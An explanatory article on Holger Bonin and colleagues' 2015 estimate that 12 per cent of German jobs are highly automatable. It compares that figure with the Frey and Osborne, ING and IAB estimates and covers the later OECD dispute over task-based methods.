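# Holger Bonin's 12 per cent automation estimate for Germany and the dispute over it

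## How 47 per cent for the United States became 12 per cent for Germany

Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, calculated that 12% of jobs in Germany had a high probability of being automatable. They delivered their short report, *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* ("Transfer of the Frey/Osborne study (2013) to Germany"), to the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs on 14 April 2015. The ministry had commissioned them to apply a study of the United States to Germany. In that study, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had put the share at 47%.

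Both numbers are estimates of technical potential, meaning work that machines could do. How many people will lose their jobs also depends on wages, prices, laws and new kinds of work, which neither calculation includes.

Later writers mostly cite the ZEW report as "Bonin et al.", so the figure has become associated with Bonin alone, though the report names all three economists as its project team. Bonin was the senior contact for the ministry. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* published by the IHS, the Vienna institute he has directed since 2023, he headed ZEW's department for labour markets, personnel management and social policy from 2007 to 2016 and was also a professor of economics in Kassel from 2012.

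### Frey and Osborne's method

Economists used to draw the line between human and machine work at routine. In a model of 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had computers replacing people in tasks that follow explicit rules and helping them in the rest. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that machine learning and mobile robots had made this line obsolete, because a machine with enough data can also do many tasks for which nobody can write down the rules. They kept the form of the older model:

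Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here Q is output, C is computer capital, L_S is labour in tasks susceptible to automation and L_NS is labour in tasks that are not. Since C and L_S simply add up, computers can replace the whole of L_S once they are cheap enough. Everything then turns on what belongs in L_NS, and Frey and Osborne admitted three kinds of work, which they called engineering bottlenecks:

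- perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room;
- creative intelligence, the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new and valuable;
- social intelligence, as in negotiating, persuading or caring for someone.

Frey and Osborne expected none of the three obstacles to automation to be overcome within the next decade or two. Bonin and colleagues pointed out that Frey and Osborne therefore assume all other work can be automated.

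Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Labor Department database with detailed descriptions of 903 occupations, which they merged into 702 to match official employment figures. With a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they went through the job descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and gave each a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment could perform every task of the job, provided the data existed. Cashiers, taxi drivers and insurance underwriters were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters were among the 33 that got a 0.

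Next they took nine ratings from O*NET to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence, and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of the ratings measure how demanding the work is. For manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb is rated low and open-heart surgery high.

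With these nine ratings, x, they fitted a binary model, that is, a statistical model trained on yes-or-no labels:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

The function f is a flexible curve (a Gaussian process), so a rating can matter a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another. To test the model, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it classify the other half, repeating this across 100 random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with 0.83 for a simpler linear version.

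The score is good, but it shows only that the nine ratings reproduce the experts' labels. Nobody could check the labels themselves against future outcomes. Bonin and colleagues pointed out that an occupation's automation probability is the probability that the experts would have classed it as automatable.

Frey and Osborne then computed this probability for all 702 occupations, from 0.3% for recreational therapists to 99% for telemarketers. These included the 70 they had labelled by hand, and some of the results contradicted their labels. Waiters, labelled as not automatable, came out at 94%, and surveyors, labelled as automatable, at 38%. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) counted the waiters as a success for the model because a restaurant chain without waiters had opened in 2016, though a single chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation.

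In the last step, Frey and Osborne grouped US employment by each occupation's estimated probability of automation. They classed occupations above 70% as high-risk, and these accounted for 47% of employment. Occupations between 30% and 70% accounted for another 19%, and those below 30% for 33%. The two wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

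Frey and Osborne wrote: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." But in the same paper they described the probability scale as a rough timeline and thought the high-scoring occupations were likely to be replaced by computers relatively soon. They also called these jobs "at risk". Bonin and colleagues objected that the term equates what machines can do with what employers will do, and suspected it had encouraged the misreadings in the press.

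### The transfer by occupation: 42 per cent

Bonin and colleagues began with the obvious way to get a German figure, the occupation-based method. They gave each German occupation the automation probability of its American counterpart and counted the workers in occupations above 70%. The method assumes that everyone in an occupation has the same probability. Researchers had already used it for Finland and for Europe as a whole.

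Matching American occupations to German ones is difficult because Germany uses its own classification. Bonin and his colleagues had to convert the American classification to the international one and then to the German one, using an official conversion table for each step. In the process, one German occupation is matched to several American ones, often with very different scores.

In an invented example, a German occupation with 100,000 workers matches four American occupations with scores of 20, 60, 85 and 95%. Giving all 100,000 workers the median score, 72.5%, would put the whole occupation in the high-risk group. Bonin and colleagues instead spread the workers evenly over the possible matches, which here puts 50,000 above the cut-off and 50,000 below. Nobody knows whether the true split is even, but Bonin and colleagues tested both methods on American data, where they could compare the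 results with the original scores, and the even spread came closer. The median shifted too many workers towards the middle of the scale.

The result was 42% for Germany and 49% for the United States. The American figure differs from the published 47% because the authors did not have Frey and Osborne's employment data and used the official statistics directly. They had at first supposed that the German share would be higher, because Germany has relatively more office and craft workers and the United States more professionals and managers. They described the differences between the two distributions as small.

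Bonin and colleagues did not want to stop at 42% because they doubted two assumptions of the occupation-based method. It assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks, and that those tasks are the same in Germany and the United States. They had survey data to check both assumptions.

### The transfer by task: 12 per cent

The data came from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Participants take tests in reading, numeracy and problem solving, and say how often they do tasks such as selling, negotiating and filling in forms at work. The questions are the same in Germany and the United States.

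For Germany, Bonin and colleagues found that the occupational group accounts for 46% of the variation in answers about long physical work, but for only 7% of the variation in negotiating and 6% in influencing people. So people in the same group can have quite different working days. But the groups are broad. At the two-digit level that PIAAC provides, the international classification has 43 groups, compared with Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations, so some of the apparent variation within an occupation must be variation between occupations that share a code.

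The coarse codes created a second matching problem, this time for individuals. Take an American respondent whom the data file lists only as a sales worker. She might be a cashier, whom Frey and Osborne score at 97%, or a retail salesperson (92%), or a supervisor of shop staff (28%). The authors needed one score for her in order to learn how scores go with tasks. They proceeded like this:

1. They copied her record once for every score she might have, and weighted the copies so that together they counted as one person.
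2. They fitted a model of how the score depends on a worker's tasks and other characteristics. Because the scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this was a fractional model, unlike the binary model that Frey and Osborne had trained on zeros and ones.
3. They used the fitted model to predict her score, compared the prediction with her possible scores, and shifted weight towards the likelier ones. If her answers resembled those of people in low-scoring work, the copy with 28% gained and the cashier's 97% lost.
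4. They fitted the model again with the new weights, and repeated the round until the weights stopped moving.

The procedure uses clear cases to help score unclear ones. Teachers and health professionals score low whichever exact occupation they belong to, and bookkeeping clerks and kitchen helpers score high. The procedure also needs the tasks of high-scoring and low-scoring workers to differ enough, a condition the authors found only partly met.

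The model contains 26 task variables. For nearly all of them, the authors converted answers about how often workers do a task into shares of working time, assuming for simplicity that nobody does two tasks at once. Another 17 variables describe the worker and the employer, including sex, age, education, test scores, income and firm size.

Doing more of a task usually goes with a lower automation probability. This holds for 19 of the 26 task variables in the authors' table of effects, including teaching, presenting, planning other people's activities and solving complex problems. Selling and exchanging information raise the probability, and the other five variables have no significant effect. The accompanying text is unreliable on this point. The authors write that almost all the tasks raise the probability, but they explain this by the survey's emphasis on activities that computers handle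 badly, which only makes sense if the tasks lower it. They also name exchanging information and negotiating as tasks that go with low probabilities, but in the table exchanging information raises the probability and negotiating has no significant effect.

After fitting the model on American workers, Bonin and colleagues applied it to German workers' answers to estimate a probability for each worker. This assumes that a task is as automatable in Germany as in the United States, which is a weaker assumption than the one about whole occupations. No expert assessed a German job at any stage. The German figure rests on the 70 labels from Oxford, which Frey and Osborne extended to 702 occupations and Bonin and colleagues then extended to American survey respondents and finally to German ones. They acknowledged that tasks may affect automatability differently in the two countries, and that only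 a direct assessment for Germany could avoid this problem.

The share of jobs above 70% came out at 12% in Germany and 9% in the United States.

| Share of workers or jobs at high risk | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's published figure | 47% | – |
| Occupation-based method, Bonin and colleagues | 49% | 42% |
| Task-based method, Bonin and colleagues | 9% | 12% |

The table shows that German jobs are not much safer than American ones, although comparing 47% with 12% can easily suggest that they are. Under the same method, the figure for Germany is only 7 points lower than the figure for the United States. Switching to the task-based method lowers the German figure by 30 points and the American figure by 40, which leaves Germany with a slightly higher share of high-risk jobs.

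Bonin and his co-authors attribute this last difference to tasks, because more Americans spend a lot of time teaching, presenting, planning for others and reading books or manuals. In their appendix they are more cautious and find no clear pattern in which variables are responsible. Tasks may not fully explain the difference, since the model also includes other characteristics. For example, German respondents did better in the numeracy test, and the model oddly associates higher numeracy with a higher automation probability. A gap of three points is probably too weak a basis for further conclusions.

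The large fall occurs because the task-based method produces far fewer extreme values than the occupation-based one and places most workers somewhere in the middle. Bonin and colleagues explained this by the content of the jobs. Many people in occupations with high scores also do interactive work that is hard to automate, so their own probability is lower than that of their occupation. A model will also give middling predictions when tasks and scores are only weakly related. Either way, the result depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. A clerk whose occupation scores 95% and whose personal score is 65% drops out of the high-risk group, though the model still rates her job as more likely automatable than not. The 12% estimate therefore does not rule out a good deal of automation in the other 88% of jobs.

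### Whose jobs score highest

Among German workers, the average automation probability falls with education, from 80% for those with no more than primary education to 18% for those with a doctorate. It also falls with income, from 61% in the lowest tenth to 20% in the highest. The pattern in the United States is similar, and Frey and Osborne had found the same tendency when they compared occupations by pay and schooling.

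These are average scores, so the 80% does not mean that four in five of the least educated will be replaced, or even that four in five hold high-risk jobs. Some of the gradient also arises because the model computes the score partly from education and income, a choice that Osborne and Frey later attacked. Because low-paid and low-skilled workers are under the most pressure to adapt and take part less often in training at work, Bonin and his co-authors suggested that the government support such training for them.

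### What the authors said the figure could not show

Bonin and colleagues spent about five pages on the limits of the exercise, and they thought even the estimate of technical potential was probably too high. The labels depend on experts, who tend to overrate new technology because they underrate how much judgement, flexibility and common sense ordinary work requires. The list of bottlenecks is probably incomplete for the same reason. Automation also faces legal, social and ethical obstacles. With driverless cars, their example, drivers may not want to hand over control, and someone has to be liable after an accident. All these corrections would lower the estimate, and the paper did not discuss whether the experts had underrated the machines.

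Even where a machine can do the work, it will replace a worker only if it is cheaper or better value in some other way, and if the firm has people who can run it. According to a study the authors cite, computer-controlled machine tools spread widely in German metalworking only after the training rules for apprentices covered them. A machine may also take over only part of a job, leaving the worker to do more of the rest. Earlier research had found that much of the adjustment to computers happened this way, with people staying in their occupations but doing different tasks.

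Automation does eliminate some jobs, but the authors weighed these losses against the jobs it creates, both in making the new technology and in firms that can sell more because their costs have fallen. They cited a study of 17 countries, including Germany, in which the industries that adopted more industrial robots raised productivity and wages without cutting hours worked. That evidence concerns an earlier generation of robots, and the authors admitted that there were few recent studies of the wider economic effects. They still thought large effects on total employment were unlikely, and insisted that nobody could derive such effects from an automation probability.

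The ministry agreed, and it published ZEW's report (2015) in its own research series. The abstract of that edition rejects as untenable the common inference that almost half of all workers could lose their jobs to digitalisation.

Bonin and his co-authors did not always keep to this distinction. In their summary they wrote, correctly, that 12 per cent of jobs have task profiles with a relatively high automation probability, but in their conclusion they wrote that "only" 12 per cent of workers in Germany are *betroffen* ("affected") by automation. That wording implies that something will happen to these workers, which the calculation does not show. It is also too narrow, since a machine that takes over a third of someone's tasks affects her whether or not her score exceeds 70 per cent.

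Two years later the slip was larger. Bonin had by then become research director at IZA, a labour research institute in Bonn. In a 2017 press release on the science news service idw, IZA wrote that by the Oxford method some 42% of existing jobs in Germany could disappear because of robots and computers, and that the share of potentially endangered jobs fell to 12% after allowing for differences in tasks.

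## 59, 42, 15 or 12 per cent: the rival figures in the German debate

Sixteen days after Bonin and colleagues delivered their report, two economists at the bank ING-DiBa published a much higher figure based on the same American scores. In *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming"), dated 30 April 2015, Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk classed 18.3 million German jobs, 59% of those they examined, as threatened in their present form. In December the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, published a figure of 15%. The four German figures all measure somewhat different things.

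### Why the same scores gave 59 and 42 per cent

Brzeski and Burk used the occupation-based method, as Bonin and colleagues had done for their 42%, and both teams took their conversion tables from the same two government agencies. Where a German occupation matched several American ones, Brzeski and Burk averaged the scores, while Bonin and colleagues spread the workers evenly across them. The teams differed more in what they added up at the end.

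Bonin and colleagues counted everybody with a score above 70%. Brzeski and Burk write only that they combined the probabilities with the employment figures, but their tables show that they multiplied the two. They list 630,000 insurance clerks with an automation probability of 66%, and count 420,000 of those jobs as threatened. The 640,000 medical and dental assistants, at 42%, add another 270,000. Neither group is high-risk by Frey and Osborne's cut-off, so neither would add anything to a count like the ZEW report's. For high-risk groups, multiplying gives a lower figure than counting. The 2.15 million office and secretarial workers, at 89%, add 1.9 million to ING's total, but a count of high-risk workers would include all 2.15 million.

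The 59% is therefore the average automation probability of the workers covered, and the 42% is the share of workers whose probability is above 70%. In the invented occupation with 100,000 workers and possible scores of 20, 60, 85 and 95%, Brzeski and Burk would average the scores to 65% and report 65,000 threatened jobs. Bonin and colleagues would put 50,000 workers in the high-risk group. If Brzeski and Burk had applied the 70% cut-off to their average, they would have put no workers in that group.

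In the same example, spreading the workers evenly over the four scores and adding up the probabilities also gives 65,000, so this matching rule would have left ING's 59% roughly unchanged. The published tables do not allow a full recount by the 70% rule. But among the 20 groups with the most threatened jobs, those above 70% contain 11.4 million workers, or 37% of everyone covered, and smaller groups would add to that.

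The estimates also differ in coverage. Both teams used the Federal Employment Agency's figures for 2014, which include people in marginal jobs as well as regular employees. Brzeski and Burk could attach scores to only 369 of 1,286 German occupations, which covered 30.9 million of 38 million workers. Leaving out the rest cannot have inflated their result by much, since the average would still be 48% if machines could do none of the missing jobs.

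In *Industrie 4.0 und Arbeitsmarktprognosen bis 2030* (2016), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) instead attributed the 59% to the greater weight of industry in Germany. Brzeski and Burk do not give this explanation, and their highest-scoring group is office workers, at 86%. Bonin and colleagues, who compared the two countries using the same method for both, found a slightly lower share of high-risk workers in Germany.

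Brzeski and Burk expected a gradual transition and new jobs, mainly in IT, and noted that many robots were still too expensive for wide use. But they also treated a probability as a forecast when they wrote that machines would take over most of the jobs in five large occupational groups.

### The IAB's count of tasks

Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes of the IAB opposed applying American scores to Germany at all. They argued that most American high-school leavers work in jobs that need no formal vocational training and often only a short introduction. In Germany, apprenticeships and the further qualifications built on them divide the middle of the labour market much more finely. Even within Europe, researchers had struggled to establish that occupations were alike, so an American and a German job with the same title could easily involve different work.

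They also distrusted predictions, because technology experts usually overestimate the effects of technological change. So they asked what machines could do already. Dengler and Matthes, in *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar* ("In hardly any occupation are people fully replaceable"), published their results in December 2015, alongside a longer research report, *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* (2015). They proceeded as follows:

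1. They took the 2013 job descriptions from BERUFENET, a database that the Federal Employment Agency uses for careers advice and job placement. It assigns about 8,000 requirements to about 3,900 occupations. Dengler and Matthes kept only the core requirements, those without which nobody can do the job.
2. They had each requirement coded three times, independently, as replaceable or not. A requirement was replaceable if computers or computer-controlled machines could already do it by following programmable rules. Sorting products and calculating passed this test. Managing and advising did not, since a computer can only support them.
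3. For each occupation they divided the number of replaceable core requirements by the number of all core requirements. This share is the substitution potential.
4. They counted the employees in occupations with a substitution potential above 70%. There were 4.4 million, or 15% of all employees who pay social insurance contributions.

For averages across larger groups of occupations, they weighted each occupation by its employment in 2012.

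Mechanics who process hard coal are among the occupations at the top of the scale. Their core tasks include preparing, sieving and sorting the coal, and the coders judged that machines could do all of them, so the substitution potential is 100%. Dengler and Matthes expected these mechanics to spend more of their time controlling, monitoring and repairing the automated plant, and did not conclude that the occupation would disappear. If, for illustration, the three tasks named above were the whole list and BERUFENET then added monitoring and repair as two core tasks that machines cannot do, the potential would fall from 3/3 to 3/5, or 60%. The occupation would then drop out of the high group, although machines could still do the same tasks as before.

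Few occupations have a potential of either 100% or zero. Of the roughly 1,200 occupations in this part of the analysis, 20 have a potential of 100%, and they employ only 0.4% of workers. Proofreading is one of the 20, because it consists only of checking spelling, grammar and typography. Another 170 occupations have a potential of zero, including bus drivers, teachers, hairdressers and carers for the elderly.

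Dengler and Matthes applied a strict test. They classed driving as something machines could not yet do, because self-driving vehicles in 2015 existed only for trials, on certain routes and with partial autonomy. They applied the same rule to care robots. Brzeski and Burk, using the Oxford scores, gave bus, lorry and other drivers as a group a score of 55% and counted 650,000 of these jobs as threatened.

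Dengler and Matthes also published the number of employees for every ten-point step of the scale, and from these numbers one can work out how much the 15% owes to the cut-off:

| Cut-off for a high substitution potential | Share of insured employees above it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 70% (used by Dengler and Matthes) | 15% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 50% | 40% |

Two in five insured employees worked in occupations where machines could already do more than half of the core tasks. Adding up the potentials as ING added up its probabilities, using the midpoint of each step, also gives about 40 per cent. A headline of either 15 or 40 per cent would have been a fair summary of the same data.

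### Why 15 per cent does not confirm 12 per cent

The IAB's figure supports the ZEW report less than it first seems to. Both institutes looked at tasks and arrived at a figure far below 42%, but they differ on almost everything that goes into the calculation.

| | Bonin and colleagues: 12% | Dengler and Matthes: 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgement | Expert labels for 70 US occupations, extended by statistical models | Direct coding of German core tasks |
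| What gets a value | Each worker | Each occupation |
| Time frame | The next 10 to 20 years, after Frey and Osborne | Already possible |
| Population | Workers aged 16 to 65 in the PIAAC survey | Employees who pay social insurance, so no civil servants or self-employed people |
| Meaning of "above 70%" | Probability that the experts would call the job automatable | Share of core tasks that machines could do |

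The most important difference is in what "70%" means. The Oxford group gave an occupation a 1 only if machines could do every one of its tasks. An occupation in which machines could do three quarters of the work belongs in the IAB's high group, but by the Oxford rule it should get a 0. The IAB category closest to the Oxford label of 1, a potential of 100%, contains 0.4% of employees. A probability of 75% in the ZEW report does not measure how many of a worker's tasks a machine could do.

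The difference in time frame is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because Frey and Osborne also asked about state-of-the-art equipment and introduced the 10 to 20 years only when they interpreted the scores. The main difference is in how much they assumed. Frey and Osborne supposed that the necessary data would be available, while Dengler and Matthes, at the IAB, required technology that was ready for regular use in Germany. Taxi drivers could therefore count as automatable in the first study and bus drivers as irreplaceable in the second. The IAB also has to recalculate its figure as technology improves, and in *Substitution potential of occupations*, Dengler and Matthes (2018) already put the share at 25% for 2016.

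The two figures appear to describe jobs held by different kinds of people. In the ZEW report, the average automation probability falls steeply with education. Dengler and Matthes found hardly any difference between unskilled jobs, with an average substitution potential of 46.0%, and jobs that require at least two years of vocational training, with 45.4%. The average fell only above that level, to 33.4% in jobs for people with a master craftsman's certificate or a bachelor's degree, and to 18.8% in jobs that require at least four years of higher education. They explained that unskilled workers often do manual tasks that are hard to turn into programmable rules, while some of the work of trained colleagues is easier to automate.

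ZEW groups workers by their schooling, while Dengler and Matthes group them by the demands of their jobs. Some of the contrast may come from this difference, and some from ZEW's use of education as a predictor. Even so, the ZEW report's figures imply that training programmes should concentrate on the least qualified, whereas Dengler and Matthes wanted more training for skilled workers too.

Replicating the 12% estimate would mean repeating the ZEW calculation on other data, or at least showing that another method identifies the same workers. Dengler and Matthes did neither, and had not set out to. They applied Frey and Osborne's 70% threshold to a different quantity. With a 60% threshold, their result would have been 24%, twice the ZEW figure, so the apparent agreement depends on the choice of threshold.

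### One value for a whole occupation

Although Dengler and Matthes started from tasks, they still gave everyone in an occupation the same substitution potential, the assumption Bonin and colleagues had criticised in the occupation-based method. Two office clerks with the same job title get the same value, even if one deals with customers all day and the other enters data.

Dengler and Matthes defended their method mainly against transfers of American estimates to Germany. They had German job descriptions, needed no conversion between classifications, and judged the tasks directly. They agreed with Bonin and colleagues that machines take over individual tasks rather than whole occupations, citing the ZEW report. But this does not answer the point about people who share an occupation.

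The detail of their data partly addresses it, since BERUFENET separates many jobs that PIAAC puts into one of its 43 broad groups. The remaining variation among people within a single BERUFENET occupation is unknown, because the job descriptions, which careers advisers use, cover what the work normally requires rather than what individual workers do.

Another weakness of the count is that it gives each core requirement equal weight, whether it takes up hours every day or comes up once a month. An occupation with a potential of 75% may therefore leave people with much more or much less than a quarter of their working hours. Bonin and colleagues at least tried to convert survey answers into working time, but they had to extrapolate from 70 American labels to millions of German jobs. For that step, the IAB's direct coding is clearly the better evidence. Neither institute had both good judgements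 about tasks and good information about individual workers.

### Which figure people quoted

The labour ministry commissioned the ZEW report while preparing a wider debate. In April 2015, the month ZEW delivered the report, the ministry published a Green Paper called *Working 4.0*. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, the Green Paper was the starting point for a new forum on the future of work. The ministry later commissioned ZEW to study the effects of digitalisation on employment, unemployment and wages, which could not be inferred from an automation probability.

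The Bundestag's committee on digital affairs misattributed a figure in the questions it sent to experts for a session on digital work on 30 September 2015. One question credited "Osborne and Frey" with a potential loss of 18 million jobs worldwide, but Frey and Osborne had studied only the United States. The figure is almost certainly Brzeski and Burk's 18.3 million for Germany.

*Fragenkatalog zum Fachgespräch zum Thema „Digitale Arbeit“* (2015), the written reply by the IAB and the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, described the American result accurately but did not correct the 18 million figure. Dengler, Matthes and their co-authors told the committee that studies transferring the American scores directly to German occupations had found similarly high numbers. They cited Bonin and colleagues on the legal and social obstacles to automation but did not mention the 12 per cent estimate.

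IAB researchers gave the committee an estimate of jobs lost and gained, which none of the four figures provides. In a scenario of faster digitalisation in industry, they and their partners expected up to 490,000 jobs to disappear and 430,000 new ones to appear, leaving 60,000 fewer jobs by 2030 than in a scenario without the change. This result depends on the scenario's assumptions, which the researchers described as favourable to the economy.

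The 12% preferred in the ZEW report was again missing from Dengler and Matthes's short report in December. They wrote that Brzeski and Burk had arrived at 59% for Germany and that Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn, with a somewhat different approach, had arrived at about 42%. They cited the ZEW report twice more, for the point about tasks and for the obstacles to automation. They also described Frey and Osborne's 47% as an "automation probability", though it is the share of workers in occupations with a high probability of automation.

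A year later, *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment* (Dengler 2016) opened in the same way. Dengler wrote the paper for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. She grouped Bonin and colleagues with Brzeski and Burk as researchers who recode American occupations, and added that such studies "often find similarly high values for Germany".

A reasonable explanation for leaving out the 12% is that Dengler and Matthes were criticising the direct transfer of American scores, which is how the ZEW report got its 42%. But Bonin and colleagues had calculated the 42% largely to show what was wrong with it. The omission also makes the IAB's case look stronger than it is, because a reader who sees only 59, 42 and 15% will conclude that German data brought the number down, when the ZEW report had got an even lower number from the American labels.

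The trade unions' side preferred the 12%. *Digitalisierung* (2015), an article in Böckler Impuls, the magazine of the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, compared ZEW's 12% with the Oxford 47% and left out the 42%. Its headline says that there is no reason for horror scenarios. The article repeated the warning that machines can change jobs without replacing them, but then described the 12% as the share of employees whose job is threatened by automation, the same mistake it criticised in the media. The caption of its chart of the ZEW results by education also refers to "the risk of losing one's job through automation".

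The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages did better, apart from the remark about German industry. In March 2016 they gave members of parliament all four figures, explained why ZEW had gone from 42 to 12%, and added that the calculation leaves out costs, changes in jobs and new employment. In 2018 they again correctly presented the 42% as the result of a direct transfer.

Bonin's later institute, IZA, compared the 12% estimate with a survey of employees. IZA (2017) and the careers network XING had asked 1,272 employees aged 25 to 54 whether new technology could make their current work disappear within five years, and 12.6% said yes. IZA wrote that the ZEW figure apparently agreed with the employees' own assessment. But the employees were asked about losing their work by 2022, while the ZEW figure concerned what machines might be able to do over the next 10 to 20 years and was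 not a forecast of what employers would decide. The two shares could match even if none of the worried employees had a high-risk job. The researchers also asked XING members, of whom only 2.3% expected their work to disappear.

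## The international dispute over the task-based method

Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who wrote the ZEW report with Holger Bonin, soon applied its method to other OECD countries. They worked with Melanie Arntz, acting head of the ZEW department that Bonin had led. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) estimated that on average 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk. The three thank Bonin for his comments, but he is not an author of that paper.

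### From one country to 32

Like the ZEW report, the OECD paper used a fractional model. Arntz and her co-authors fitted it to American answers in the PIAAC survey and then used it to score workers in the other countries. The high-risk share ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. The figures for Germany and the United States, 12% and 9%, match those in the ZEW report but do not independently confirm them, since both papers used the same survey and essentially the same model.

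The gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States and this 9% reflects several changes, because the two teams used different data, occupational codes and statistical models. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) tried to isolate the effect of differences in tasks within occupations. Their own version of the occupation-based method gave 38% for the United States. When they allowed for these task differences and left everything else the same, the share fell to 9%. By this reckoning, task differences explain 29 of the 38 percentage points between 47% and 9%, and the other changes explain nine.

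In a second OECD paper, *Automation, skills use and training*, Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) covered 32 countries and wanted to stay closer to the Oxford experts' original assessment. They returned to the 70 occupations that the experts had labelled, chose survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, and used finer occupational codes. According to Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, Nedelkoska and Quintini fitted their model on Canadian workers, for whom PIAAC data with detailed codes existed, and applied it to the other countries.

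The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) gives their main result as 14% of jobs at high risk. Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, so the model gave almost half of all jobs a better than even chance of being automatable. The low figures do not depend on PIAAC alone. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used a different survey, which covered skills and jobs in the European Union, and Lorenz and colleagues report his high-risk share as 14% too.

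### Education, income and sex as predictors

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey replied to both groups. One of their objections applied only to the 9% estimate, which they attributed to the University of Mannheim, although ZEW is a separate institute. The model behind that estimate predicts automation partly from a worker's sex, education and income. Under this model, an accountant's job is less automatable the more he earns, and a female taxi driver with a doctorate is at less risk from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. People in automatable jobs do tend to have less schooling and lower pay, but Osborne and Frey saw no reason why automation should replace only one of two people who do the same work.

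Osborne and Frey were right about the inputs. In the results that Bonin and colleagues published, the predicted probability of automation is lower for women and falls with education and earnings. The 2016 paper uses the same inputs. But Osborne and Frey exaggerated when they wrote that the Mannheim model does not rely primarily on tasks, since 26 of the 43 variables in the ZEW report are task variables.

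One can calculate the effect of these characteristics from the coefficients in the 2016 paper, assuming the model uses the usual logistic curve. For a worker with a predicted probability of 50%, changing only the sex from male to female lowers the prediction by less than one percentage point. Moving from the lowest of three education levels to the highest lowers it by 12 points, and moving from the lower of two income groups to the higher lowers it by about seven. A poorly educated worker at 75% would drop to 65% with a university degree, and so leave the high-risk group even though her tasks stayed the same.

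PIAAC records how often people write articles or solve complex problems, but little about how difficult that work is. A worker's education may indicate the difficulty, which is a possible reason to use it as an input. However, the model already includes the level of education the job requires, which is a better indicator because it describes the job rather than the person.

Using education in the model also affects the comparison between Germany and the United States. The ZEW report had attributed Germany's slightly higher share of high-risk jobs to differences in tasks. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues reweighted the German workers to match the American mix of education levels, which removed 3.1 points of the 3.2-point gap. They concluded that Germany has more workers at the education levels associated with automatable tasks. But a model that lowers people's risk scores for having a degree will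 produce some of this result by itself.

Osborne and Frey suggested that the second OECD paper, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, may have found a higher share, 14% instead of 9%, because it left out demographic variables. However, these averages cover different sets of countries. For the United States alone, Lorenz and colleagues report that Nedelkoska and Quintini found 10%, almost the same as the Mannheim group's 9%. Other differences between the two models could offset each other, but demographic variables are unlikely to explain much of the gap between these estimates and Frey and Osborne's 47%.

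### How much colleagues' work differs

Osborne and Frey also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation, an objection that applies to both groups. They argued that a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. In response to the 2018 OECD paper, they argued that all truck drivers would become exposed to automation once autonomous vehicles arrive. They found it hard to believe that differences between workers in the same occupation could explain a fall from 47% to 14%. They asked the OECD to publish its results by occupation, because two or three occupations might account for the whole 14%.

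According to the ZEW report, occupational group accounts for 46.2% of the variation in physical work over long periods in Germany, but only 4.2% of the variation in planning one's own activities. For half of the 26 tasks, the share is below 10%.

The other 95.8% of the variation in planning may include differences between jobs, because one of PIAAC's broad groups combines taxi drivers, lorry drivers and crane operators. Some of it is also error, since two people with identical working days may give different answers about how often they plan their activities. The analysis is good evidence against treating everyone in such a group alike, but Frey and Osborne's occupations were much narrower.

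Arntz and colleagues avoided this problem for two occupations in 2016 by using an American survey with detailed codes. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a score of 98%, but only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who had scored 92%, the share was 4%.

Arntz and her co-authors presented both examples as reasons to look at individual jobs, but the two support different criticisms. Bookkeepers seem to differ from one another. But if 96% of salespeople work in groups or deal with people in person, they are much alike in this respect, and the example isn't evidence of variation within the occupation. If such contact prevents automation, Frey and Osborne's score for salespeople was too high, and a better score for the whole occupation would have corrected the error.

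Osborne and Frey also argued, against both groups, that whether contact with people prevents automation depends partly on how firms organise work. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them eventually adopted the tractor. Firms can simplify and standardise work so that a machine can do it. If ten bookkeepers each spend a few hours a week with clients, a survey would find interactive work in all ten jobs. But if the firm gave all the client meetings to two of them, software might be able to do the other eight jobs.

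Any estimate based on what workers do today has a serious weakness, because it takes the present division of labour as fixed. Firms could reorganise the work, but this costs money and can make the service worse, so whether they attempt it depends on wages and prices, which neither side included. Arntz and colleagues expected workers to adapt as well, by moving to tasks that complement the machines, so the same flexibility that could help a firm eliminate a job could also protect it.

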